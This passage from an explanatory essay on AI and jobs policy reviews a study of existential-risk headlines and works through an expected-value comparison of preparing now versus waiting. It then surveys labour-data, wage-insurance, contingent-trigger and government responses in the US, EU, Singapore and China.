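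Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings that AI threatens humanity make people care less about its present harms. The University of Zurich study, which found more concern about immediate harms than about humanity's survival, consisted of three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. One group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style consistent across groups.

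Headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently make people less concerned about immediate harms. In the first experiment, concern that AI could cause such harms rose slightly. In the second, participants thought the harms would matter less if they happened, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but this narrowly missed statistical significance after correcting for multiple tests. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment.

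This is good evidence that individuals can worry about both at once. But the participants read a few headlines in one sitting, and the critics' claim is mostly about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A government department has a fixed budget and a legislature has limited hours, so one subject can push out another. Researchers would have to track grants, staff and hearings over several years to find out whether this happens.

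The conflict also depends on the kind of preparation. Research on controlling superintelligent machines does nothing for a translator who lost work last year, but better unemployment benefits would help that translator immediately and would also help in a later upheaval. The distraction argument is weakest against the measures that matter most for jobs, which gives a government a reason to start with them.

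### When does waiting pay?

A small calculation with invented numbers shows which disagreements matter most. Suppose there is a 30% chance of an upheaval that would cause an avoidable loss of 20. Preparing costs 1 and prevents the loss if the plan fits what actually happens. Plans made now fit half the time, so early action is expected to gain

0.3 × 0.5 × 20 − 1 = 2

A government that waits pays only if the upheaval comes, and it understands the problem better by then, so its plans fit 80% of the time. But it also has to get them working before the damage is done. If it succeeds in catching up 60% of the time, waiting is expected to gain

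0.3 × (0.6 × 0.8 × 20 − 1) = 2.58

If it catches up only 20% of the time, waiting gains 0.66. Early action and waiting are equally good when the chance of catching up is about 48%.

A government can also combine the two by preparing now and paying for a new plan if the upheaval comes and the first plan doesn't fit. The table shows the expected gain from each strategy, and repeats the calculation with a 14% chance of upheaval:

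| Chance of upheaval | Chance of catching up | Prepare now | Wait | Prepare now, revise later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 2.00 | 2.58 | 3.29 |
| 30% | 20% | 2.00 | 0.66 | 2.33 |
| 14% | 60% | 0.40 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| 14% | 20% | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.55 |

Even if the chance of upheaval is halved to 14%, waiting is better only if governments can catch up reasonably often. McAfee and Korinek could agree on how likely each outcome of AI is and still disagree about policy, because only one of them trusts governments to respond in time.

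The calculation also supports McAfee's own proposal. At a 30% chance of upheaval, raising the chance of catching up from 20% to 60% increases the value of waiting by 1.92 times the cost of a full plan. A government that intends to wait should therefore be willing to pay up to that much in advance for the ability to respond quickly.

These figures leave out Smith's worry because they count only the money wasted on a wrong plan, not any other harm it does. Even with a 30% chance of upheaval, early plans turn out unnecessary or unsuitable 85% of the time. If each of those failures also did damage of about 2.4, for example by blocking useful inventions, that would cancel the whole gain from early action. The case for acting early is therefore good for measures that do no harm if they turn out to be wrong, but poor for those that restrict a technology on a guess.

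### Measures that help in slow and fast scenarios

Narayanan and Kapoor think it matters more that the two camps agree on policies than on predictions, and they warn that even the easy policies will be hard to carry out. Four kinds of measures would be useful whether change is slow or fast.

Better data on AI and employment would be worth having even if AI turned out to change little. *'We are driving in the fog'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a dashboard that Brynjolfsson's team built to follow ADP's payroll records almost in real time, but those records do not show which employers use AI. Slok, of Apollo, found that five common measures of exposure to AI disagree most about the jobs that seem most at risk, such as those of telemarketers, tax preparers and writers. Governments could resolve much of that disagreement by asking employers what they use AI for and linking the answers to payroll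 records.

Unemployment benefits replace part of a lost wage for a while. Wage insurance tops up the pay of people who have to take a lower-paid job, as many telephone operators did. The United States ran a small wage insurance scheme for workers over 50 who lost their jobs to foreign trade. It paid half the difference between the old wage and the new one, up to $10,000 over two years, and stopped accepting new groups of workers in 2022.

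Neither kind of insurance helps graduates who can't find a first job, and that is the loss AI has probably caused so far. A scheme designed with AI in mind would also have to support people looking for a first job. Temporary payments couldn't make up for a lasting collapse in wages, which would require a permanent source of income. But an office that can already pay millions of people accurately would help deliver that income too.

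A legislature can pass rules now that take effect only if some measure crosses a threshold. American states already have to extend unemployment benefits when their unemployment rates rise far enough. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a trigger for AI, such as when it has automated half the work of machine-learning researchers. They fear that if every advance is modest, people will never agree that anything serious has begun.

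In the economists' forecast for rapid AI progress, most people who lose their jobs stop looking for work, so a rule tied to the unemployment rate might never take effect in the scenario it was written for. The labour force participation rate of people aged 25 to 54 would be a better trigger, and population ageing has little effect on it. A contingent rule costs almost nothing if the threshold is never crossed, although a later legislature can repeal it once it requires spending.

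MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025 that American and British civil servants in sensitive areas could not easily use the best publicly available AI models. Governments could change their purchasing rules and start training staff now. This would help them respond faster to other problems, though officials would also have to learn when not to trust the models' advice.

### What governments have done

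In the United States, a June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary framework for testing the safety of powerful AI models, but it does not address their effects on jobs. Paul Lekas, a lobbyist for the software industry, told Guggenheim a month later that the country still had no established process for assessing models before release.

House Democrats held a session on AI policy the day after the economists released their statement, focusing mainly on jobs, energy and child safety. Many senior Democrats told Guggenheim privately that they would rather not publish a bill on the most advanced AI until the next Congress, when they expected to control the House. Some wanted to halt data centre construction, but others opposed this because of competition with China. Mordecai Kurz, a Stanford economist who signed the statement, thought it too weak to help legislators choose because it set out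 no principle for the government to follow.

Other governments have acted on job losses without waiting to learn how many AI will cause. In 2021 the European Union extended a fund for workers who lose their jobs to globalisation to also cover mass redundancies caused by automation. In April 2025 Singapore, which had long avoided unemployment benefits, began paying lower- and middle-income people who lose their jobs up to 6,000 Singapore dollars over six months while they look for work or retrain. In July 2026 China declined to set a numerical target for new urban jobs over the next five years, according to Platformer. Its planners may have been thinking of AI, but a slowing economy and a shrinking workforce would also have made a target harder to set.
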